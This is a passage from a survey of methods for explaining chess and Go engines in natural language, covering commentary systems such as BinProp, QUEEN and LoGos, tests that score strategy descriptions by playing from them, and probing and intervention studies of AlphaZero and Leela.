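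To explain a preference, the method picks features that distinguish the two sets of continuations and also matter in chess generally, and a language model puts them into words. This comes closer to explaining Stockfish's choice than the earlier systems' comments do, because Stockfish's own evaluations and continuations determine which features the method picks. Stockfish's network may still compute something else that is only correlated with those features.

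The test uses positions that the language model has not seen. Some follow the better move, some follow the weaker one, and some come from lines that start with the better move but then lose the advantage. This last group reveals accidental features such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which may separate a few examples but have nothing to do with the advantage. A feature's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

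Averaged over eight language models, features that the models proposed directly scored 0.08, and BinProp's scored 0.24. The best model reached 0.30. Concept-guided commentary, run with that same model, scored 0.05, although a comment got zero if the model could not turn it into a working program with the same meaning. All these scores are below the roughly 0.35 that a program would average by tossing a coin for every position, since it would be right about half the time in each group. Real features score lower because they often hold in nearly every position that grows out of the same game, and so fail one group completely. The scores are more useful for comparing methods than for showing that any feature is reliable.

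There is some evidence that the features track how Stockfish ranks continuations. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten features and checked how often each agreed with Stockfish about which continuation was better. Sets with higher scores agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.66. This result is relevant to behavioural faithfulness because it compares the rankings the features imply with the engine's own.

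Fifteen titled players also compared BinProp's explanations with the language models' direct ones. They chose BinProp's 59.9% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no preference. Titled players can make sense of terse features that would mean nothing to a beginner.

### QUEEN: a model that plays and explains

The most ambitious system so far is QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues released in October 2026. QUEEN, described earlier, joins Leela to a small language model and chooses its own moves. For any position, it writes an analysis, a recommended move and a principal variation.

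The bridge between the two networks uses cross-attention, a mechanism that lets one network draw on another's activations. At each word, the language model assigns a weight to each of the 64 squares and takes in a weighted mixture of Leela's activations for them. Leela's early layers feed the language model's early layers, and Leela's later layers feed the later ones. These links have no effect at first and strengthen during training. The researchers first train only the bridge and some new vocabulary for pieces and squares, leaving both networks unchanged.

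Training begins with questions whose answers a program can verify, in four stages:

| Stage | Typical question | Accuracy on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Current moves | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| Future board | After bishop to h4, what is on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Future moves | After pawn to e4, what attacks d5? | 96.07% |

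The later questions may involve up to eight moves. Once the model can answer them, it learns to write explanations from about 8,600 examples by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger language model. After this step, its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, was 1782. Versions without Leela or without the question training were rated 514, the rating the researchers give to a model that lost all its games. So the model's play depends on what it gets from Leela, at least at this early stage.

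The explanations were fluent, but the moves were often poor or even illegal. The researchers then improved both with a loop:

1. The model analyses a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish counts all three as mistakes, its own choice replaces the worst.
2. The model analyses, from scratch, the position that each move leads to.
3. If it recommends a mistake in one of those positions, the process starts again from there. The aim is to find a position that is too hard for the model but whose successors are not.
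4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, with instructions to add no chess ideas of its own.
5. The researchers discard the result if Stockfish finds its main line worse than the model's earlier one, and train the model on what remains.

The idea comes from the Bellman update, a rule in reinforcement learning that revises the value of a situation using the values of the situations that can follow it. It suits explanation well. For example, if one of the three moves took the free pawn from the earlier example, the analysis of the next position should reveal the check that wins a rook. The combined text can then give that check as the reason to leave the pawn alone.

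Over seven rounds, the rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730, and GPT-5.6-Sol was rated 2071. Each rating is based on 32 games, so the dip in the fifth round may be noise. In 1,000 tactical puzzles, QUEEN's first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6% of the time, and its whole predicted line did so 68.8% of the time.

Its use of chess concepts is much weaker. GPT-5.6-Sol, the judge, gave it 2.76 out of 5 for this, compared with 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol itself. A 3 means that an analysis is broadly right but contains serious false claims about themes such as forks or leads in development. The judge may favour its own writing, but the low score is believable. One sample analysis describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, though black knights start on b8 and g8. Bhaskar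 and colleagues suggest that false ideas survive when the loop combines analyses. Stockfish filters out bad moves at several points, but no step filters out false explanations of good moves.

### Whose choice does QUEEN explain?

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's preferred move and makes up a reason afterwards. They used 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were almost equally good. QUEEN chose Leela's preferred move in 462 positions, another of Leela's top five moves in 391, and a move outside the top five in 147. The researchers take the 538 disagreements as a sign that QUEEN doesn't just copy Leela.

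The disagreements rule out exact copying, but they come from positions where several moves are nearly tied and the choice makes almost no difference. An imperfect copy would also differ from Leela most often in those positions. Where only one move is good, agreement would be weak evidence of copying, because any strong player would find that move.

They also mean that QUEEN's text cannot be an account of Leela's decisions. In 538 positions, the text recommends a move that Leela would not have played. In the other 462, the two systems choose the same move but may do so for different reasons. This may not matter to a chess student, but anyone who wants to understand Leela would be reading about the choices of a different system that uses Leela's activations.

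QUEEN's text might still explain QUEEN's own choice. The analysis comes before the final recommendation, so it could help cause the move, unlike a separate commentator's words. But the sample analysis describes the position in general terms, gives queen to c2 as the best move, and then rejects the pawn move e4 because a black knight could reach g4. The written argument against e4 comes too late to have caused the earlier statement that queen to c2 is best, although the model may have computed something similar internally.

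QUEEN's training gives a further reason for doubt. When Qwen combines three analyses, it must treat the move that leads to the lowest evaluation for the opponent as the best, even if the prose makes another move sound better. QUEEN therefore learns from texts written to justify a verdict that was given in advance.

A variant of QUEEN shows this gap even more clearly. Its first training examples came from templates instead of GPT-5.6-Sol. Stockfish chose the moves using its neural network's scores, but the templates took their reasons from the old handwritten concepts, such as mobility and king safety. After three rounds of the loop, the variant was rated 2497 and the original 2346. A model can therefore learn to play very well from explanations whose stated reasons did not decide the moves, so its strength is not evidence that the reasons it gives are the real ones.

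Moving White's pawn from h2 to h3 in the sample position would directly test whether the knight's jump to g4 lowers QUEEN's rating of e4. The pawn would then guard g4, so if the jump is the reason, QUEEN should rate e4 more highly. The evaluations of QUEEN cover its playing strength, its predicted lines and the quality of its prose, but include no such test.

### Go

Researchers have built and evaluated far fewer commentary systems for Go than for chess. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 annotated games, but used the comments to study what Go networks represent, not to generate new ones. *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) includes generated explanations, but scores them by how much their wording overlaps with reference explanations, a measure that hardly changes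 if a comment calls a dead group alive.

*GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger comparison, with human comments on 2,857 Go moves and 2,159 chess moves, along with material from football, basketball and an online video game. For Go and chess, language models received the board and recent moves but no engine output, so they could only justify the moves. The researchers split the analytical part of each comment into claims and the logical links between them, and a language model checked each against the state of the game. Across all five games, human analysis passed 78% of these checks, while six language models averaged 25%. On a sample of the board-game moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 21% to 53% when it could reason at length before answering.

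Zheng and colleagues call this measure "analytical faithfulness", but it measures whether a comment is true of the game, which is correctness in the sense used here. The judge is also a weak point. Hebbar and colleagues found that a language model missed 48% of a set of confirmed errors without chess tools and 21% with them.

LoGos, a language model that plays Go, relies on an engine much more heavily. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to annotate ten million positions with its ten most likely moves, the variations that follow them and their winning chances. They used a template to turn these annotations into step-by-step analyses for training, and added 100,000 human comments. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly and for estimating their winning chances accurately, but not for reasoning correctly.

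The result plays at about professional level. Strong amateurs checked 226 of its answers:

| Explanation | Good move | Bad move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

LoGos chose good moves 96% of the time, but only 55% of its explanations were clearly correct. Some misused technical terms, of which Go has more than 600. Others were too vague to be wrong, such as "establishing strong positional influence" in the opening. LoGos no longer uses KataGo when it plays, so, like QUEEN, it can explain only its own choices, not another system's. The amateurs judged whether its reasons were good Go, not whether those reasons had produced the move.

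*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests whether a further-trained version of LoGos still judges an atari properly when the surrounding stones change. An atari is a threat to capture stones on the next move, and beginners learn it early. When the model's predicted winning chances show a clear preference, it can usually reject plainly inferior moves, but it has trouble judging an atari's strategic value. A reader could therefore get a comment that uses the term correctly but misjudges whether the threat matters.

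BinProp is the only one of these systems whose Go explanations depend on what KataGo prefers in the given position. Press and Golubev used the same procedure as in chess, with KataGo in place of Stockfish. They found features such as having fewer stones in groups that are close to capture. The best model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still below what coin tosses would get. The panel of masters judged only the chess explanations.

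## Putting a whole strategy into words

Move-by-move commentary covers one decision at a time, whereas a strategy specifies an action for every situation. A chess engine has a strategy in this sense even though nobody has written it down, because anyone can set up a position and run the engine to get its best move.

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) calls the task of describing such a map "strategy verbalization". One of the paper's puzzles shows why a sentence about a single move is not enough. White's queen can take a knight on d5, where Black's queen can recapture. "The queen takes the knight to win a piece" is true, but a beginner who knows only that will take the knight, lose the queen and not know what to do next. White should then move a knight to c7, which checks the king and attacks Black's queen, so White wins the queen back. If Black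 moves a pawn to e6 or a rook to d8 instead of recapturing, White should take the black queen on d7. The beginner needs all of these instructions to play the position as the engine would.

### A plan for noughts and crosses

Cui and colleagues use noughts and crosses to show how a plan can look sound and still fail. Noughts moves first. Crosses goes down this list, uses the first rule that applies, and chooses at random between equally good squares:

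1. Complete a line of three.
2. Block the opponent's line of three.
3. Take the centre.
4. Take a corner.
5. Take a side.

The list is a complete strategy, since it gives a move in any position. If noughts opens in the centre, crosses takes a corner and never loses. If noughts opens in a corner, the game can go like this:

| Turn | Noughts | Crosses | Rule crosses used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | Centre | 3 |
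| 2 | Bottom right | Top right | 4 |
| 3 | Bottom left | Blocks one line | 2 |
| 4 | Completes the other line | | |

After the third turn, noughts threatens to complete both the left column and the bottom row, and crosses can block only one. Crosses made a mistake by taking a corner on the second turn. A side square would have forced noughts to block, and the game would have been a draw.

Someone who watched only games with the centre opening would think the plan was safe. Game theorists call a strategy exploitable if some opponent can beat it, and they judge it by its result against the opponent that does best against it. A description of a strategy can fail in the same way. If it covers only the principal variation, the line of play in which both sides make their best moves, the reader will do well until the opponent plays something else.

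### From the engine's tree to a paragraph

Cui and colleagues work with chess puzzles, each of which starts from one position and lasts a few moves. The solver makes the first and last moves. For the solver's turns, their program keeps only Stockfish's best move. For the opponent's turns, it has to keep several moves because the solver can't control which one the opponent plays. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so the program keeps only the few that Stockfish ranks highest, usually three.

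This makes an enormous difference to the size of the tree. In a puzzle with three moves by the solver and two by the opponent, keeping k replies at each of the opponent's turns gives a tree with

1 + 2k + 2k²

moves in it. That is 5 moves for the principal variation alone (k = 1), 25 moves for three replies, and 2,521 moves for all 35.

A language model, the explainer, receives the position and the pruned tree, with instructions to write a short description that another player could follow. In some versions, it also receives concept words, such as the names of tactics, that Lichess users have attached to the puzzle. In others, a second copy of the model criticises the description and the first copy revises it, up to three times.

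### Scoring a description by playing from it

To score a description, Cui and colleagues give it to a player and see how well the player does. The player may be a person or a language model. The test, which they call Tree-Expanded Puzzle Playing, has four steps:

1. The player reads the description and makes a move.
2. Stockfish picks the opponent's three best replies.
3. The player answers each reply, and Stockfish evaluates the three resulting positions.
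4. The test continues from the position that is worst for the player. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the puzzle ends.

The player's score is the evaluation of the final position, converted from centipawns (cp) by the Lichess formula for winning chances:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × cp))

Suppose a description covers the opponent's expected reply but leaves out another good one. After the expected reply, the player ends up five pawns (500 centipawns) ahead, which scores 1 / (1 + e^(−1.84)), or 0.86. After the other reply, the player makes a mistake and ends up a pawn behind, which scores 1 / (1 + e^(0.368)), or 0.41. Tree-Expanded Puzzle Playing gives this description 0.41, whereas a test on the main line alone would give it 0.86.

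Lichess uses the formula because raw centipawns mislead people. Losing 300 centipawns in a level position is a serious blunder, and it lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.25. Losing 300 when 900 ahead lowers the score only from 0.96 to 0.90.

The test looks at three replies and follows one of them, so it can miss a trap elsewhere in the tree, and the true worst-case score may be lower. The explainer's tree and the test both use Stockfish's top three replies, so a player who follows the engine's moves will never meet a reply in the test that was missing from the explainer's tree. But a beginner's real opponents often play weaker moves outside the top three, which neither the description nor the test covers.

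### What language models did with the descriptions

The main experiment used 100 Lichess puzzles and two language models. One was o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that won a chess tournament for language models that year. The other, gpt-oss-120b, is a much weaker chess player. o3 is no longer the leader: according to HKU SPACE's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), a copy of a Google post, two Gemini 3 models topped the chess table by February 2026. In these results, o3 wrote all the descriptions:

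| What the player received | Score of o3 | Score of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| The position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept words | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| A description based on the concept words | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| A description based on the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same description after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish's choice of every move | 0.877 | 0.877 |

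Without help, o3 scored 0.255 below Stockfish. The unrevised description closed three quarters of that gap and the tree closed nine tenths, so putting the tree into words lost only a little information. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the descriptions from the tree, o3 still scored 0.795, so they were not a private code that only o3 could read.

Concept words did not help o3. Kim and colleagues, whose concept-guided method improved commentary on single moves, argue that concepts such as king safety condense complex strategies into terms that people understand. That may be true for listeners who can already work out the moves, but other players can't tell from the phrase "king safety" which piece to move or what to do after an unexpected reply.

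The weaker model improved with concept words, and improved more when o3 had expanded them into a description. Cui and colleagues read those descriptions and found that o3 had added specific moves from its own knowledge of chess. This is risky because the moves can be illegal. In one puzzle, Black is in check and the only legal capture is king takes rook, but both models, working from the concept words alone, recommended captures by the queen.

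Revision helped only when the explainer was good enough at chess to criticise its own work. With gpt-oss-120b as the explainer, revision lowered o3's score from 0.795 to 0.678. In the puzzle just mentioned, gpt-oss-120b's first description gave the right moves. Its revised description still began with the right capture, but followed it with a long series of invented checks and the conclusion that Black was lost, although Black wins a rook in the engine's main line.

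### Thirty students

Cui and colleagues also recruited 30 university students. They took 30 puzzles from Murray Chandler's book *Chess Tactics for Kids* and used its solutions as the human-written descriptions. o3 wrote the machine descriptions from the pruned tree, without revision. Each student solved ten puzzles with no description, ten with the book's and ten with o3's, and the researchers rotated the puzzles so that each one appeared under all three conditions. The description stayed on the screen while the student played.

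Twenty-five of the students gave a Chess.com rating. The table groups them by rating and shows scores for the test with three replies and for the main line alone. The best possible score is 0.722 in both.

| Player | Three replies: no text | Human text | Machine text | Main line: no text | Human text | Machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
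| Up to 800 | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.528 | 0.556 |
| 801–1300 | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.459 | 0.584 | 0.641 |
| 1301–2000 | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.581 | 0.569 | 0.663 | 0.657 |
| o3 | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of description helped every group. With the book's text, the lowest-rated students did better than the middle group without any text. These lowest-rated students are the closest in the study to non-experts, though they already knew the rules and played enough to have a rating.

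Overall, the machine text scored slightly higher than the human text on the main line (0.604 against 0.573) and slightly lower with three replies (0.513 against 0.531). With only 30 students and standard deviations of about 0.12 to 0.13, either difference could be chance. The gains over no text are larger and easier to believe. Still, the machine text's score fell by 0.091 when the opponent could leave the main line, compared with 0.042 for the human text, and it fell more in all three rating groups.

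One possible reason is that students may have found it easier to work from one clear idea than from a list of moves. For the puzzle with the queen capture on d5, the book calls the move a temporary sacrifice and explains that a knight fork will win the queen back. It does not mention any other reply. o3's description also mentions the fork, but it covers three replies, with a move against each. It also mistakenly calls the knight on d5 a pawn. One student noticed an error of this kind, and Cui and colleagues warn that such errors can lead a player to the wrong move.

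The last row of the table shows the risk of using language models in place of human readers. With three replies, the machine text closed 69% of the gap between the unaided score and the best possible score for o3, but 27% for the students. o3 also did better with the machine text than with the human text in both tests, whereas the students' preference depended on the test. A developer who tuned descriptions to suit o3 could easily end up with text that helps people less.

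### The engine's moves without its reasons

Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it preserves the strategy well enough for a player to choose the intended moves. This is behavioural faithfulness, restricted to positions that can arise from one puzzle. Their score measures this only indirectly, because a player who finds a different but equally good move scores the same as one who finds the engine's move.

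The score does not measure whether a description gives the engine's actual reasons. When o3 was the player, the tree, which is just a set of moves to play, scored as well as the best description or better. The explainer gets only this tree from Stockfish's computation, so when it writes that a move brings the king to safety, that reason comes from its general knowledge of chess. A false reason does not lower the score if the move given with it is right. In the puzzle where Black's king must take a rook, one of o3's descriptions says that the king captures "the d6-knight, removing the main attacker". All the moves in that description are correct, so a player who followed them would get full marks.

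A low score is also hard to interpret, because the player may have caused it. Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 positions from Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, a game that o3 plays badly. It scored 0.083 without help, 0.388 with a description and 0.453 with the tree, out of a possible 0.651. The tree contained the right moves, so a player that always followed it would have scored close to 0.651. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3 treats the tree as a hint and still relies on its own judgement. People probably do this too, and a student who distrusts a correct instruction will lower its score.

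### Length against coverage

A longer description can cover more replies, but it takes longer to read. The tree grows quickly as replies are added. When Cui and colleagues kept six replies at each turn, some trees were too long for o3 to take in at all. The descriptions grew much more slowly. In one short puzzle, going from one reply to five expanded the tree from 3 moves to 11, while the description only about doubled in length.

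Some of these cuts are harmless, such as remarks about calm king moves and solid positions, but in longer puzzles the explainer sometimes dropped whole branches of the tree. A reader can't notice a missing branch, because the description reads just as smoothly without it. The impossibility result of Suzuki and Wang does not establish how much faithfulness a short explanation must lose, but playing from the description gives at least a rough measure of the loss for one puzzle and one kind of reader.

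Listing replies can't work for a whole game. Even if the opponent has only three replies per turn, a puzzle with five moves by the solver has a tree of 241 moves, and games often last 40 moves or more. The alternative is to state rules that apply in many positions. The five rules for noughts and crosses cover the entire game in about twenty words. A player who follows them can still lose, but a list of eight rules, including one for preventing double threats, guarantees at least a draw.

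This can work well when the strategy is simple. In an earlier project, *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022), one program computed a near-optimal strategy for gathering information before a decision. A second program imitated the strategy with a logical formula, a third turned the formula into ordered steps, and a fixed dictionary translated the steps into English. For planning a road trip, the result was two sentences: look up hotel prices at the most distant stops first, and continue until you have seen them all or found the lowest possible price. The two sentences cover every situation that can arise in the task.

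In an experiment with 109 people, those who saw the instructions made 50% of their look-ups in line with the strategy, compared with 28% for the others. In a similar task about mortgages, the share of correct choices rose from 47% to 81%. The form of the instructions mattered as well as their length, since people in a smaller experiment followed the same strategy more accurately as ordered steps (85%) than as a flowchart (69%). Becker and colleagues acknowledge that people may have followed the instructions without understanding why they worked. The same may be true of the chess students.

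Rules can also be too general for a reader to predict what the agent will do. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, had a language model summarise agents in small grid worlds from records of 50 runs each. One summary described an agent as keeping to the right-hand wall and moving forward until it meets an obstacle, which a reader could use to predict its path. Another said an agent "consistently avoids lava", which is compatible with many routes. Experts judged about 82% of the summaries' points correct, counting partial matches as half, but a point can be correct without showing what the agent will do next. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a summary should be reasonably short and still give the user sufficient information. Playing from a description directly tests whether it gives sufficient information, because the player has to guess when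 an instruction is vague.

*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) introduced the imitation method that Becker and colleagues built on. It suggests that the most promising problems are those where people's intuitions are poor and the best strategy is fairly simple. Becker and colleagues accept that some strategies may be too complex for any verbal description to approximate well. Chess is probably an example. The descriptions that helped the students did so by naming specific moves, and an instruction such as "if the queen takes on b6, recapture with the a-pawn" is useless in the next game.

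## Concepts inside chess and Go engines

A rule that helps in other games, such as "keep your king safe", has to use general terms. Explaining an engine's strategy in such terms assumes that something inside the engine corresponds to them. McGrath and colleagues warn in the preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that otherwise people are likely to get "some alternative rationalisation" instead of an account of what the network computes.

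AlphaZero is a good test case because nobody taught it human concepts. If its network contains them, it must have learned them through play.

### Finding a concept with a probe

Researchers usually treat a concept as a direction in a network's activations. If a layer had only two activations, each chess position would be a point on a flat map, and king safety might be the direction north-east. Positions further north-east would then have safer kings. The same idea applies to real layers, which have thousands of activations. The concept vectors that Kim and colleagues used for commentary are such directions.

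A probe is a simple formula that estimates a concept from the activations:

estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, the w's are weights that together give the direction, and b is a constant. In the published version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues trained their probes in four steps:

1. They ran positions from human games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations at every layer.
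2. A program calculated the true value of each concept in each position. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, such as the mobility of the pieces. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops.
3. For each concept and layer, they found the weights that best predicted the true values in up to 100,000 positions. They left the network itself unchanged.
4. They tested each probe on positions it had not seen.

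A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about the concept. The concept may be easy to read from the board, or the probe may find a useful pattern among thousands of random numbers. The researchers therefore also trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. For many concepts, including whether a player can capture the opposing queen and whether the opponent threatens mate in one, these probes did badly while probes on the trained network did well. Accuracy typically rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the trained network, it rose over roughly the first ten of 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off.

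AlphaZero's internal concepts do not exactly match human ones. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe of its network was most wrong about Stockfish's total score. In 12 of them the probe's estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish searches to the end of an exchange before it evaluates the position, so its evaluation can ignore the coming capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network probably has to anticipate the rest. An explainer that used Stockfish's label for what the probe finds in AlphaZero would miss this difference.

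### Detection does not show use

A probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but the network may not use that information when it chooses a move. Similarly, a security camera's footage can show that it is raining even if the alarm doesn't respond to rain.

Stockfish's "imbalance" score adjusts the value of the pieces for particular combinations, such as a pair of bishops. McGrath and colleagues could read this score from the early layers of AlphaZero's network, but not from the last layer that the policy and value heads share. When they fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation from six Stockfish concepts, imbalance also got a weight of almost zero. An explainer with a probe on an early layer might write that AlphaZero kept its bishops because of the imbalance score, but this would probably be a confabulation.

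In the same formula, material and space were the first concepts to gain weight during training. King safety, mobility and threats became important later. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, reached a similar conclusion before seeing the other results, by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He judged that the version from step 16,000 had a crude understanding of material, and that the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety. This agreement is good evidence that the concepts describe how AlphaZero's play changed, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because a concept could gain weight in the formula merely by varying with something else the network uses.

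A more direct test is whether an agent acts on a concept. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* cites research on an agent that plays the board game Hex. The agent's network encodes which places on the board no longer matter, but the agent still plays there.

Some preferences may have no conceptual reason. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black can reply by moving a pawn to a6 or a knight to f6, and many players consider these moves equally good. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs of AlphaZero. Two of the resulting networks gave the pawn move a probability above 85%, and the other two gave the knight move about 90%. The difference came from chance events in training. An explainer could list the merits of the pawn move, but those merits are the same in all four runs, so they cannot explain why only two of the networks prefer it.

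Probes may also work least well close to the final decision. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines another network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. The deeper layers may encode concepts that people don't have, or familiar concepts in a form that the probes can't detect.

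### Look-ahead in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether Leela's network uses information about future moves when it runs without Leela's search program. They did this by intervening on the network's activations.

In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6, where a pawn captures it. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A network could find the knight move by representing the rook move that follows, or because it has learned that knight sacrifices tend to work against kings in this kind of position. The explanation "It gave up the knight because the rook then mates on h4" is mechanistically faithful only if the rook move plays a part in the computation.

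The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. They then ran three interventions.

The first, activation patching, replaces some of the network's activations with those from another position. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board but overwrote the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. In layer 10, overwriting the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, which matter for obvious reasons, the most sensitive other square had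 an average effect equivalent to a cut to only about 37%.

They also looked at attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between squares. One head often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. The researchers set this link to zero, changing one number out of about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a cut from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

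Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves, so a knight head links each square to those a knight could reach. In longer puzzles, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's destination through the heads for the piece making that move. This had at least as large an effect in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

A probe could also predict the third move's destination from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network. The interventions matter more than the probe because they show that Leela's choice depends on information about a future move. In positions like these, an explanation that mentions the rook's mate on h4 can give a real cause of Leela's choice.

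Jenner and colleagues had picked unusually hard puzzles and traced only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. The seventh seems to be close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines of play. Interfering with the squares of one line often made Leela choose the other, so the network seems to consider alternatives.

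But the results depended heavily on the type of position. The fifth move's destination mattered a lot when the opponent had just captured the piece that made the third move and the fifth move went to a new square. It hardly mattered when the fifth move captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. Leela therefore looks several moves ahead in some positions, but an explainer can't assume it does so in the position a beginner is asking about.

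### The right move, overruled

Even when Leela does look ahead, the result may not decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela would choose if its network stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move was the top choice at a middle layer, but the final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", as they call them, and repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues.

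Look-ahead still worked. The third move's destination had an unusually large effect, and probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves affected Stockfish 8's scores for king safety and threats, and found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves.

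To test whether this preference was the cause, they added a direction to Leela's activations that reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously got wrong and failed 129 that it had previously got right, so the change did more than make its play reckless.

An explainer with access only to Leela's look-ahead would find the sacrifice and the mate that follows in a forgotten puzzle, and might wrongly predict that Leela will play the sacrifice. A faithful explanation has to include both the winning line the network computed and the preference for safety that outweighed it. "Safety" is an approximate label, because the researchers borrowed Stockfish's definition of it and do not know exactly how Leela's network implements the preference.

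The explanation would also change if Leela used its search program, because the full engine finds the forgotten moves when it searches enough. An accurate explanation of the network can therefore be wrong about the full engine.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, looked for concepts in a newer Leela network without choosing them in advance. They broke down its layers into features, which are directions active on only a few squares at a time. They then worked out what some of the features respond to and tested these labels against the rules of chess. One feature was active on every opposing knight and nowhere else. Another, labelled as a threat of checkmate by the opposing queen, was less reliable. It was active for only a tenth of the real threats, and in a third of the cases where it was active there was no such threat,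 so an explainer that reported a mate threat whenever it was active would often be wrong. *Chessformer* (2026) applied a similar method to another chess network, Maia-3, and found features for forks and pins that were most active on the squares involved.

In one position studied by Lin and colleagues, White can checkmate immediately with the queen. Leela's network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defensive considerations involving White's pawn on g2, and their interventions supported this account. This is only one case, but it resembles the forgotten puzzles and shows that human chess terms can describe a network's mistakes as well as its good moves.

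### Teaching grandmasters without words

Probes can only find concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their method has five steps:

1. **Choose positions.** They select positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.
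2. **Extract a vector.** AlphaZero's search gives a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers look for a vector whose score is higher along the preferred line than along the inferior ones, at every step. They favour vectors with few non-zero weights, so that each contains as little irrelevant information as possible.
3. **Find prototypes.** These are other positions in which the same vector separates the preferred line from an inferior one.
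4. **Check that the concept is teachable.** The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version in fewer than 20% of the test positions. It trains on some of the prototypes and takes a test on the rest. For comparison, the researchers also train it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. **Check that the concept is new.** The researchers try to rebuild the vector from patterns in AlphaZero's activations, first on its own games and then on human ones. They keep the concept if AlphaZero's games always give the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

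For a yes-or-no concept that people can already label, a probe needs examples with and without it. Here the search supplies the contrast, so nobody has to name the concept first. In symbols, the condition in the second step is

v · a(preferred line, step t) > v · a(inferior line, step t)

where v is the concept vector and a is the list of activations. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

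Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both checks. The last check compares how AlphaZero represents its own games with how it represents human ones, so a concept can pass even if some grandmaster has had the same idea.

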